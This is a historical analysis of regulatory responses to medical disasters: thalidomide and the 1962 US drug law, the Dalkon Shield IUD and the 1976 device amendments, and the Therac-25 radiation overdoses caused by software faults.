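Hooper and Henderson, who want Congress to repeal the efficacy requirement, argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy. They quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believe thalidomide could have passed the tests required after 1962. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and an application of average size would have included too few affected births for anyone to notice a pattern. Taussig, who had done much to publicise the danger, was convinced that the American system before the law would have approved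 the drug.

Hooper and Henderson also deny that Kelsey was a heroine. They repeat a story from a man who says he later worked with her. In his account, she had lost some of Merrell's papers and asked for more data partly to hide the loss. The story is second-hand and conflicts with Swann's account, in which the application itself was poor. They make a stronger point when they say that the FDA learned of the birth defects from doctors in Germany and Australia rather than discovering them itself. Kelsey had asked Merrell the right question about pregnancy, but the company had not answered it when the news came.

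The argument is fairly convincing for a drug on its way to approval, but much weaker for the Americans whom thalidomide injured. About ten of the 17 children were affected because Merrell handed out an unapproved drug on a huge scale in the name of research, and the 1962 law dealt with that practice. A company now had to tell the FDA how it would run a trial and who would conduct it, and the doctors had to sign agreements to keep records. These rules would not have revealed the danger of thalidomide, but a trial with a few dozen doctors would have exposed far fewer pregnant women, and records would have helped the FDA find the remaining tablets in 1962.

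A longer review could also have helped because patients in other countries were already taking the drug. Kelsey's objections delayed it for 14 months, and Americans escaped because the birth defects were discovered abroad during that time. Hooper and Henderson compare those foreign patients to canaries in a coal mine. If every country had waited as long, doctors would have discovered the defects later, and the delay would have protected far fewer people.

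Kefauver answered the complaint that efficacy was beside the point by arguing that a harmless but useless drug can injure a patient who takes it instead of one that works. A regulator also has to know a drug's benefits before it can decide which risks are acceptable, and the FDA had started to reason this way before 1962. Swann says that in selected cases the agency had decided that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. According to Reason, opponents had objected that the 1938 law gave the FDA no authority to judge efficacy. The new law, prompted by thalidomide, settled the dispute in the agency's favour, and to that extent it gave legal backing to a practice that was already spreading.

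### The same drug in other countries

Before thalidomide, British law controlled the quality of some medicines but did not require companies to show that a drug was safe or effective. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, an expert body that reviewed new medicines under a voluntary agreement with manufacturers. Doctors also began to report suspected side effects on yellow cards. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of one drug used in people and animals, attributes both the committee and the cards to the thalidomide disaster. Parliament did not make licensing compulsory until the Medicines Act of 1968.

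Other European governments acted at different speeds. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, adopted its first law on medicines, Directive 65/65, in 1965. It required member countries to pass laws banning the sale of medicines without authorisation. Belgium had already passed a law in 1964 that covered safety, efficacy and quality. West Germany had adopted its first comprehensive drug law in May 1961, six months before Lenz's announcement, but it only made companies register their medicines. An amendment in 1964 made them submit reports of their tests, and a new law in 1976 required full approval, with proof of efficacy.

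| Place | Response | Year | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kefauver-Harris amendments | 1962 | Prove safety and efficacy before sale |
| Britain | Committee on Safety of Drugs | 1963 | Submit new drugs for review, by voluntary agreement |
| Belgium | Law on medicines | 1964 | Meet standards of safety, efficacy and quality |
| EEC | Directive 65/65 | 1965 | Obtain authorisation, once each country had changed its law |
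| Britain | Medicines Act | 1968 | Obtain a licence before sale |
| West Germany | New drug law | 1976 | Prove safety, efficacy and quality before sale |

The countries acted in almost the opposite order from what the amount of harm would predict. West Germany had thousands of affected children, more than any other country, and took nearly 15 years to require full approval. Fraser and colleagues put the number of affected British babies at 2,000, and Britain took seven years to pass a law. The United States had about 17 affected children and acted within a year.

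Pending bills explain part of the difference. Kefauver had spent two years holding hearings and drafting before the scandal made it possible to pass his bill. The United States also had an agency that had reviewed new drugs since 1938. Congress only needed to strengthen that system, while Britain and West Germany had to build one.

West Germany's politicians had also just finished a drug law when the scandal broke, and few legislatures want to reopen a law that is a few months old. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window may have been partly closed already. A weak new law may therefore delay a stronger one for longer than having no law would, although one case is not enough to establish this.

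The British committee may have had a similar effect, by giving the government a quick response and making legislation less urgent. British officials were also wary of upsetting a successful export industry, which was partly why they had decided against controls on drug costs in the 1950s, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*. But the committee began protecting patients about five years before Parliament acted, so comparing only the statutes makes Britain look slower than it was.

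Press coverage may matter as well. The American story had a heroine in Kelsey, a company that had pressured her, and a disaster narrowly avoided. Legislators could support Kefauver's bill as a way to give her agency the powers it deserved. In West Germany, a domestic company had developed the drug and sold it legally, so an inquiry would have embarrassed both industry and government.

These explanations are hard to separate with so few countries. Some of the later laws may also have had little to do with thalidomide. In their survey, Fraser and colleagues list the Belgian law of 1964 and a Danish one of 1968 without saying what prompted them, and by 1976 West Germany had to change its law to comply with EEC directives. The comparison does show, however, that countries with more victims did not always pass laws sooner.

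### The review of older drugs

Congress passed the law three months after the story in the *Post*, but carrying it out took far longer. The new rules for trials took effect in February 1963, but the requirement that drugs be effective also covered drugs that companies had been selling for years. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let about 3,400 drugs onto the market after checking mainly their safety. The law gave the agency two years to review them all and classify each as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective.

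The FDA lacked the money and staff for the review. Fraser and colleagues quote a later recollection that the first thing the agency did after the new law "was nothing". The review made little progress until 1966, when a new commissioner, James Goddard, made it a priority. He asked the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council for help, and the academy appointed 30 committees of scientists and doctors to assess the evidence.

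The FDA had no say in choosing the committees, and the public did not learn who their members were until the work was finished. Members were expected to step aside when they had a conflict of interest, but nobody assessed their conflicts. The committees' opinions did not bind the FDA, but the agency generally followed them. It listed the drugs it accepted as effective in the Orange Book, which pharmacists and insurers still use to decide when a cheaper generic can replace a branded drug. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want their products listed.

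In 1965, the efficacy rule applied to new drugs but, in practice, not to most of the medicines in a pharmacy. The lag between the law and its application would be a few months if measured to the rules for new drugs, and about four years if measured to the start of serious work on the old ones. This delay was not unusual, because a legislature can set a deadline more easily than it can find the experts to meet it.

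### Peltzman and the cost of lost drugs

The most influential criticism of the 1962 law came from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1973. He compared the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active substance) approved after 1962 with the number he would have expected from earlier trends. Approvals were 61% below his projection. According to Glauberman's summary of his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he estimated the loss at 25 new drugs a year. Together, the two figures imply a projection of about 41 approvals a year and an actual total of about 16.

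The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, and a fall in numbers would do patients no harm if those were the only drugs missing. Peltzman concluded that the law had worked like an arbitrary quota, keeping out good drugs along with bad ones. Hooper and Henderson go further and argue that the law has caused more deaths than thalidomide did. They point out that doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has never reviewed, and that patients accept this.

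Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. Glauberman quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who complained that Congress had held hundreds of hearings on drugs the agency should not have approved and hardly any on drugs it had failed to approve. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify, but it is usually impossible to identify those who died because nobody developed the drug they needed.

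The size of Peltzman's estimate is open to doubt because it depends on a projection of what would have happened without the law, and the law was not the only thing that changed in 1962. Thalidomide had frightened companies, doctors and FDA reviewers. Some of them would have become more careful even under the old rules, so the estimate may attribute the effect of the scandal to the law. The starting date is also somewhat unclear, because the FDA had begun to consider efficacy in the 1950s.

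By Hooper and Henderson's own figures, the cost of developing each approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, after inflation. One change in the law could explain a sudden jump in the 1960s, but it does not easily explain an increase that continued for half a century, unless the FDA kept raising its demands or the remaining diseases became harder to treat.

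Supporters of regulation also questioned whether a free market could provide the information patients need. A 1977 article in the Cato Institute's archive reported that manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs in Latin America than in the United States, and disclosed less about the hazards. The FDA set standards for such material in the United States, while Latin American markets were relatively free. The article concluded that concern for reputation was not enough to keep companies honest. Hooper and Henderson reply that lawsuits and bad publicity give companies strong reasons to avoid dangerous drugs. Their argument is stronger for safety than for efficacy, because a patient who takes a useless pill and recovers naturally has no reason to sue.

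Doctors would also struggle to judge efficacy from their own patients, which is what Hooper and Henderson want them to do. Many illnesses improve without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few cases a year cannot tell whether a drug helped. Peltzman may still be right that the law delayed or prevented some valuable medicines, but how many is uncertain, and we cannot tell from a count of approvals how much good each missing drug would have done.

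Congress kept the efficacy requirement, but both Congress and the FDA later made exceptions. In 1983 Congress gave companies tax deductions and exclusive marketing rights for drugs against rare diseases. From 1987 the FDA expanded access to unapproved drugs for seriously ill patients, and in 1992 it began to allow some promising drugs onto the market before companies had fully shown that the drugs worked. These changes count against Romano's idea that regulation only gets stricter, though they came at least 20 years after the law.

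Thalidomide returned under strict controls. In July 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take a pregnancy test every month.

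## The Dalkon Shield and the American device law of 1976

Congress set aside a proposal for a device law in 1962, when thalidomide was in the news, and did not pass one until 1976. By then about two million American women had used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive whose maker had never had to prove it safe. According to a timeline in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*, the Shield prompted the 1976 law, but the Senate had passed a device bill before the Shield became a scandal.

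### A contraceptive sold without review

The Shield was an intrauterine device (IUD), a small object that a doctor places in the womb to prevent pregnancy. It was an oval piece of plastic slightly larger than a dime, with fins along both sides to hold it in place. Hugh Davis, who ran a family planning clinic at Johns Hopkins University, developed it with Irwin Lerner and tried it on 640 women. In February 1970 he reported a pregnancy rate of 1.1% a year, lower than for other IUDs. He did not tell readers about his financial interest in the device.

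A.H. Robins, a drug company that had never sold a contraceptive and had no gynaecologist on its staff, bought the rights to the Dalkon Shield on 12 June 1970 for $750,000 and a royalty. *Hawkinson v. AH Robins Co., Inc* (Matsch, 1984), a federal judge's findings in the cases of 12 injured women, describes how little the company checked. Four days before the purchase, its medical director visited Davis and learned of 26 pregnancies after 832 insertions. *Tetuan v. AH Robins Co* (Allegrucci, 1987), a ruling of the Kansas Supreme Court, put the annual pregnancy rate implied by those figures at 5.3% or more, but Robins still advertised a rate of 1.1%.

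Robins began selling the Shield nationally in January 1971. It had not tested the device first, and American law did not require it to. Robins gave doctors hundreds of thousands of copies of Davis's article and hired a public relations firm to promote the device in newspapers and women's magazines. It sold more than a million Shields in the first year at $4.35 each, and each cost about 30 cents to make.

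The prospect of a device law did influence Robins for a while. An internal memo from November 1970 gave two reasons for long-term studies: the company needed data for marketing, and it expected Congress to pass a law requiring it to present evidence. Robins started a study with ten doctors, but Matsch found that it was badly designed and run, and that the company lost interest once the threat of government controls receded. A pending bill can evidently change a company's behaviour, though perhaps only while the company expects it to pass.

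### The tail string

An IUD has a string that hangs through the cervix into the vagina, so the woman can check that the device is in place and a doctor can pull it out. The Shield's fins made it harder to remove, so it needed a stronger string. Most other IUDs had a single solid filament, but the Shield's designers used a bundle of 200 to 400 fine filaments inside a nylon sheath that was open at both ends.

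The vagina contains bacteria, but the womb is normally sterile, partly because mucus in the cervix kills bacteria on their way up. The Shield's string was a bundle of fine filaments in a nylon sheath, and liquid climbs between such filaments as oil climbs a lamp wick. According to the wicking theory, the liquid carried bacteria up inside the sheath, where the mucus could not reach them, and into the womb through the sheath's open end or through breaks in the nylon, which decayed in the body. The worst cases were in women who became pregnant while wearing a Shield. Some had a septic abortion, which is a miscarriage with an infection of the womb, and the infection could spread through the body before there was any sign of where it had started. One woman who died had first complained of a sore throat and earache.

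Robins learned of the wicking problem from Lerner within three weeks of buying the device. In the summer of 1971 Wayne Crowder, a quality supervisor at the factory, stood one end of a string in a beaker of water and later squeezed water out of the other end. He suggested heat-sealing the ends. Allegrucci records Crowder's testimony that the head of the factory thought this would cost too much. Robins was also short of Shields and did not want to slow production. In late 1974 a company doctor wrote that heat sealing would have been "a good thing to have done 4 years ago".

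Doctors sent warnings too. In June 1972 Thad Earl, who had been a paid consultant to Robins, wrote that six of his patients had become pregnant with a Shield in place. He removed one device and that woman carried her baby to term, but the other five miscarried and developed infections. He thought it hazardous to leave the device in during pregnancy, but nobody at Robins followed this up. In December an Army doctor, Russel Thomsen, urged the company to withdraw the Shield until it could show the device was safe. Robins added a warning about fatal infections to its information for doctors in October 1973.

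The courts disagreed about the company's motives. Matsch described a disorganised firm whose staff did not understand what the reports meant. The Kansas jury found fraud after a former company lawyer testified that in early 1975, on his superiors' orders, he had arranged for employees to burn hundreds of documents about wicking.

Experiments mostly supported the theory. Howard Tatum, who had invented a competing IUD, showed in 1974 that the string could draw fluid along its whole length. A bacteriologist at Robins also saw bacteria climb the string but found no essential difference between it and single-filament strings, though Matsch noted flaws in his methods. In 1983 Harvey Bank found that fluid travelled the length of the Shield's string in about 90 minutes but did not move through single filaments or heat-sealed strings. How much of the illness the string caused is less clear. Other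 doctors blamed the device's shape or its large surface. Public Citizen (1975), a consumer group that wanted the FDA to regulate all IUDs as drugs, thought it unlikely that the string alone was responsible.

### Deaths, septic abortions and the end of sales

In May 1974 Robins wrote to American doctors about septic abortions and recommended that they remove the Shield from any woman who became pregnant. The next month a medical journal published an article by Donald Christian, a doctor at the University of Arizona, on pregnant women with IUDs who had died, four of whom used the Shield. Later totals come from Public Citizen's letter to the FDA, congressional testimony by the government's senior health official, Cooper (1975), and the agency's magazine, FDA Consumer (1975).

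| Date | Source | Dalkon Shield | All IUDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 1974 | Robins's letter to doctors | 36 septic abortions, 4 of them fatal | Not given |
| 28 January 1975 | Public Citizen, using FDA reports | 14 deaths (13 in pregnancy); 223 infected miscarriages | 21 deaths in pregnancy; 291 infected miscarriages |
| 28 July 1975 | Cooper | Not given | 43 deaths; 315 septic abortions |
| September 1975 | FDA Consumer | 9 deaths and 245 non-fatal septic abortions beyond those first reported | 43 deaths; 313 non-fatal septic abortions |

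These counts of reports do not show how fast women were falling ill, because doctors probably reported older cases as well as new ones after the publicity of mid-1974. The Shield's share of the total is more informative. In January 1975 it accounted for 77% of the infected miscarriages and 62% of the deaths in pregnancy, although Public Citizen estimated that only about a third of the IUDs then in use were Shields. Publicity could have inflated that share too, because doctors had heard about the Shield in particular. However, a federal Center for Disease Control survey covering the first half of 1973, before most of the publicity, linked the Shield to 54% of pregnancy-related hospital admissions among IUD users, but to only one of five deaths.

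The FDA asked Robins to stop selling the Shield on 26 June 1974, and the company suspended American sales two days later. It did not recall the devices women were already wearing, and it kept selling abroad. In October an FDA advisory committee recommended that the suspension continue until there were better data. In December the agency nevertheless agreed that sales could resume, with a single-filament string and a register of the doctors who used the device. A committee member resigned in protest. Robins never resumed sales, and it gave up the plan in August 1975. It waited until 1980 to recommend removal for all remaining users and until 1984 to offer to pay for it.

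Researchers also studied pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the upper genital tract that was far more common than septic abortion. According to Allegrucci's summary of the trial evidence, a 1976 study from the Center for Disease Control found that the risk with the Shield was three times the risk with other IUDs. A 1983 study by Lee and Ory found that it was eight times the risk without an IUD, rising to 15.6 times with long use. Robins produced several studies that found no link, but it had helped pay for them, and the court noted substantial evidence against their quality.

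The added risk may still have been smaller than Lee and Ory's figures suggest. Some women without an IUD have partners who use condoms, which protect against infection, so any IUD looks worse when its users are compared with women who have none. According to the timeline in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations*, early studies found a higher risk for all IUDs, and later ones found the other IUDs safe. The Shield's reputation did not recover in the same way, and in 1983 the FDA advised women who still had one to have it removed. Even Matsch, who wrote that in this dispute "what is unknown is far more significant than what is known", ruled that the Shield was defective. Most investigators concluded that it was more dangerous than its competitors but disagreed on how much more.

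### A law in preparation since 1962

Peter Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer from 1971 to 1975, helped write the device law. The Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) summarises his later account of it. In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress one bill on drugs and another that covered devices. The device proposal would have applied the whole drug approval system to devices, including those already on sale, which would have had 18 to 30 months to win approval. Congress wanted to respond to thalidomide, so it passed the drug bill and said it would deal with devices the following year, but it took 14 years to do so.

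Thalidomide therefore sped up the 1962 drug law and probably delayed a device law. Losing the 1962 device bill may not have mattered much, since Hutt thought it was unworkable. The FDA could not have reviewed every device in the country within 30 months. Presidents kept asking for a device law throughout the 1960s, but no bill came close to passing.

The FDA had to take device manufacturers to court after the harm was done. The Relaxacisor was a slimming machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles, and the agency spent five years and about half a million dollars getting it off the market. Judges gave the FDA another option. In 1968 an appeals court ruled that a nylon suture was a drug. The next year the Supreme Court said the same of the Bacto-Unidisk, a laboratory disc for testing which antibiotics kill a patient's bacteria, although the disc never touches the patient. These rulings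 let the FDA treat devices such as soft contact lenses as drugs. Manufacturers now had a reason to want a device law, because the likely alternative was the slow and expensive process for new drugs.

The agency used this power for IUDs that contained copper but not for plain plastic ones like the Shield. In a September 1970 memo, which Public Citizen reprinted, FDA official Marion Finkel recommended treating IUDs as drugs and giving companies a few months to submit evidence. Robins had not yet begun national sales. The Shield escaped review partly because of a gap in the law and partly because the FDA chose not to treat it as a drug.

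After the Supreme Court's ruling, the Nixon administration set up a committee under Theodore Cooper, then director of the National Heart and Lung Institute. The committee searched the medical literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 deaths and pacemakers for 89. IUDs accounted for ten deaths but 8,000 injuries. All these cases came before the Shield went on national sale. In September 1970 the committee recommended dividing devices into three classes. Some would need only general controls, others would have to meet standards, and the riskiest would need a review before sale.

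Before Congress acted, the FDA made an inventory of about 8,000 devices and appointed panels of experts to sort them into the three classes. Hutt admits that these steps were "technically unauthorized" and says they were meant to get the attention of the House of Representatives. Like Wiley and Kefauver before him, he was an official promoting a solution he already had.

The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's report *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) lists 20 witnesses, from surgeons to manufacturers, who testified in 1973. All of them agreed that a device law was needed, although dental manufacturers wanted to be exempt. The Senate passed a device bill on 1 February 1974, three months before Robins's letter to doctors and almost five months before the company suspended sales. The House did not finish its work on device legislation that year, and the bill died.

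### What the scandal changed in Congress

On 28 January 1975 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Dalkon Shield. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare reported that every witness, including the head of the FDA, thought the proposed law could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness. The committee then asked the Senate to pass the same text it had approved in 1974, and reused most of its earlier report. The scandal gave the Senate a vivid example to support the bill but did not change what the bill said.

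Doctors' complaints about IUDs had helped the bill before the scandal. A House subcommittee held five days of hearings on IUDs in 1973. Thomsen, who had asked Robins to withdraw the Shield, told senators that year that he could legally bend a paperclip into an IUD and insert it in women without telling them it was untested.

The scandal had more chance to influence the House, which had not yet voted. But *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (O'Reilly, 2019), a memoir by a lawyer on the industry team that negotiated the final text, gives most of the credit for the law to pacemaker failures. Some General Electric pacemakers failed in 1973, killing patients in Florida, the home state of Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee. The memoir mentions the Shield only as another much-litigated failure. When Cooper listed device hazards for that subcommittee in July 1975,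 he also began with heart valves and pacemakers, and said that about 23,000 pacemakers had been involved in recalls since 1972. He put IUDs further down the list and did not name the Shield.

Hutt, quoted in MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation*, says that both chambers of Congress showed renewed interest in device legislation in late 1974 because the FDA had begun to classify devices. He was crediting his own work, and other explanations fit the timing just as well. The FDA's advisers were debating the Shield in those same months. O'Reilly blames the Watergate scandal for holding up the device bills in 1974, and it had just ended with President Nixon's resignation.

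The scandal did not cause the 1976 law. It may have hastened the House's vote, but the pacemaker failures may have done so too, and the record does not let us separate their effects. President Ford signed the act on 28 May 1976, 23 months after Robins suspended sales. The 1962 drug law came only three months after the front-page story about thalidomide. Kingdon's theory predicts that a pending bill will pass quickly after a scandal, and this bill had the support of the administration, the doctors and most of the industry. Its slow progress suggests that the Shield put much less pressure on Congress than thalidomide had.

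### From a notice to the usual route

The 1976 act adopted the Cooper Committee's three classes and left the FDA to write the performance standards for Class II. A device went into Class III, which required approval, if there was too little information to rely on general controls or a standard, and if the device either was important for supporting life or health or posed a potential unreasonable risk. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had asked Congress to require both importance and risk, so that fewer devices would need approval, but Congress kept the broader test. The act also let the FDA ban a device, require reports of harm, and order a company to notify users or to repair, replace or refund a product.

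Hutt and the other drafters set no deadline for reviewing the thousands of devices already on sale, and expected the FDA to choose its own priorities. They knew from earlier laws that old products were hard to deal with. A 1958 law gave food additives three years to win approval, and Congress had to extend the time twice. The review of older drugs under the 1962 law would still have 20 products unresolved in 2010.

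The work went slowly without a deadline or the money that the drafters had expected from Congress. O'Reilly estimates that the standards for classification were not all in place until about 1988. Between 1976 and 1990 the FDA closely examined only ten of about 1,200 Class III devices. GAO (1983), the audit office of Congress, reported, however, that many experts doubted the value of writing standards for large numbers of devices, and that some saw little use in reviewing every old device.

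An "old" device was one on the market before the day the president signed the act, so companies hurried to start selling their products before then. Procter & Gamble, where O'Reilly worked, made disposable hospital gowns and drapes in Memphis. That May the company drove a few cases across the state line into Mississippi, because a sale between states was enough to make the products "old".

New devices were supposed to go mainly through classification. A company would petition the FDA to put its product in the right class, and a Class II product would then have to meet the standard for its type. According to the Institute of Medicine, the drafters wrote Section 510(k) only as a duty to report, so that the FDA would know what was on the market. Until the law changed in 1990, the agency had no power to approve companies' reports, and a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within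 90 days.

But most of the standards did not exist, so reviewers had little to measure a Class II device against except another device. Substantial equivalence, which O'Reilly describes as a temporary bridge, became the usual way onto the market. Reviewers compared features such as material, length and curvature, and they soon accepted newer devices as predicates. They rejected only about 2% of notices for lack of clinical data. O'Reilly, whose side had wanted a fast route, concedes that substantial equivalence was not a test of safety.

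The 1976 law might not have stopped the Shield. The witnesses of January 1975 assumed that a device would have to be proved safe before sale. Under the law, the maker of a new plastic IUD could have tried instead to show that the device resembled the Lippes Loop, a plastic IUD that doctors had used for years. A careful reviewer might have asked about the Shield's unusual string, but another might have seen that both devices had strings and asked nothing further.

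## Therac-25 and the rules for medical software

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, reached American hospitals through the same kind of comparison with older devices. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from government documents, letters and testimony in lawsuits. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no government ever held an official investigation. The accidents became a standard lesson for software engineers, but the evidence that they led to the later rules for medical software is much thinner than the evidence about the accidents themselves.

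### How software replaced the interlocks

A medical accelerator treats tissue near the skin with a beam of electrons. To reach deeper tissue, it fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-rays. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment requires an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. That beam is extremely dangerous if it reaches a patient without the target and filter in place.

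The Therac-25 carried the equipment for both treatments on a turntable. In the electron position, magnets spread the weaker beam over a safe area. In the X-ray position, the target and filter sat in the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and an ordinary light that showed the operator where the beam would land. The machine was not supposed to fire in this position.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. It had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French partner. Both were versions of machines that could run without a computer, and they kept the usual interlocks, mechanical or electrical safeguards that stop the beam if something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of these and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of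 the earlier programs.

AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not explain the figure.

The FDA required only a 510(k) notice for the Therac-25. *FDA*, a teaching page from ComputingCases.org, links the finding that the machine was equivalent to older models with the software AECL had carried over from them. But the older models' safety record was a poor guide to the safety of the Therac-25. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that the Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors. Whenever a new class of students typed in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses and shut down. The error had never hurt anyone because separate circuits kept the beam off, and AECL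 had left those circuits out of the Therac-25. A reviewer could have seen the danger only by checking what stopped the beam in each machine.

### Six overdoses in 20 months

AECL installed 11 of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are later estimates and are uncertain.

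| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer; minor disability |
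| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Brain damage; died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The woman in Marietta felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL by phone whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later its engineers said it could not. About two weeks after the treatment, Still noticed a matching red patch on the patient's back, as if the burn had gone through her body. Her doctors had never seen an overdose of that size and kept sending her for more treatment. She sued in November 1985. AECL later told the FDA that it had not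 heard of the case until March 1986, though the hospital physicist in Tyler reported that the company received official notice of the suit in November.

In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept doing so until the machine had stopped five times. AECL learned of the patient's injury within days and sent an engineer. He could not reproduce the fault, but the company suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It changed the switch system and told hospitals the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. The FDA and Canadian regulators knew of the problem, but the other hospitals said nobody told them a patient had been hurt.

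In November 1985 the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL to add an independent check on the turntable and to make the machine end a treatment after certain dose errors, so that the operator could not press a key to continue. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had already recommended the independent check in September. AECL did not install the check, and only cut the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three.

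The first Yakima patient developed red stripes on her hip. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. The company answered in February with two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused the injury, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the claim of a 100,000-fold improvement had persuaded the staff that the machine could not be at fault.

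In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was already getting up when the second dose hit him. He had to pound on the door because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they told him they knew of no other overdoses and suggested an electrical fault. An outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April.

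Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine burned another patient. Hager took it out of service and worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

### Two faults in the program

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks more or less at once, which passed information to one another through shared memory. When the operator entered the type of treatment, one task set the strength of the beam and another moved the turntable.

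The first task also had to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was meant to check for corrections throughout that time, but because of a mistake it checked only while setting the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, the first task missed the correction and kept the settings for X-rays. The second task registered the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. The patient then received the very strong beam with no target or filter in the way, while the screen showed the correct prescription. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

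The fault was more likely to injure patients when the operator was experienced, because beginners typed too slowly to trigger it. The display also showed a misleadingly low dose, because so much radiation reached the detectors that it overwhelmed them.

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The operator had used the light and mirror to position the patient, then pressed "set" to return the turntable to its treatment position. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran the same test hundreds of times, adding one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero.

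The counter could go no higher than 255, and the next addition returned it to zero. If the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, the program skipped the check and fired the full beam with the mirror still in place. AECL corrected the error by having the program set the counter to a fixed number each time instead of adding one.

Nobody established which faults caused the first three overdoses. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second one in Yakima. If so, the switch that AECL spent the summer of 1985 repairing had not been faulty.

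### The FDA and the corrective plans

The FDA acted after the Texas health department told it about the accidents in Tyler. AECL filed its own report on 15 April 1986, when the agency's investigation was well under way. That day the company wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch underneath so that nobody could edit a prescription. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. On 2 May it declared the Therac-25 defective under a law on radiation-emitting products and demanded a corrective action plan.

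AECL sent its first plan in June. The FDA asked for a test plan and a description of how the company had developed the software. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed. It revised its plan in November and again in December, each time after the FDA had asked for more. Meanwhile, hospitals kept treating patients on machines with the cursor key disabled. The man in Yakima received his overdose in January. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes designed after Tyler would have prevented it, but the company had still not installed them nine months after the Tyler accidents.

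On 10 February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine, and Canada did the same. The halt lasted until August. One FDA official wrote in a memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA therefore insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable as well as repairs to the program.

The fifth and final plan, of July 1987, included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and an independent sensor on the turntable, which the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. AECL replaced the cryptic error messages, and operators could no longer continue after a dose error by pressing one key. A further safety study led to ten more hardware changes, which AECL expected to finish installing in 1989. Keeping the old kind of interlock from the start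 would have been far better, since it would probably have protected patients from undiscovered software errors.

Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive for an agency with little experience of such problems. Its questions deserve that praise more than its speed does. For nine months the FDA let hospitals rely on a taped-down key, although it knew by October 1986 that AECL had little documentation for its software.

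### Reporting gaps and the law of 1990

Since December 1984, the FDA had required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The agency depended on AECL to tell it about injuries, and AECL denied that its machine had caused them. A hospital that suspected an overdose had no easy way to learn of the others. By February 1986, AECL had heard about possible injuries in three cities, and a regulator with all three reports could have contradicted AECL's letter to Yakima. If the declaration of May 1986 counts as the disclosure, the detection lag was 11 months.

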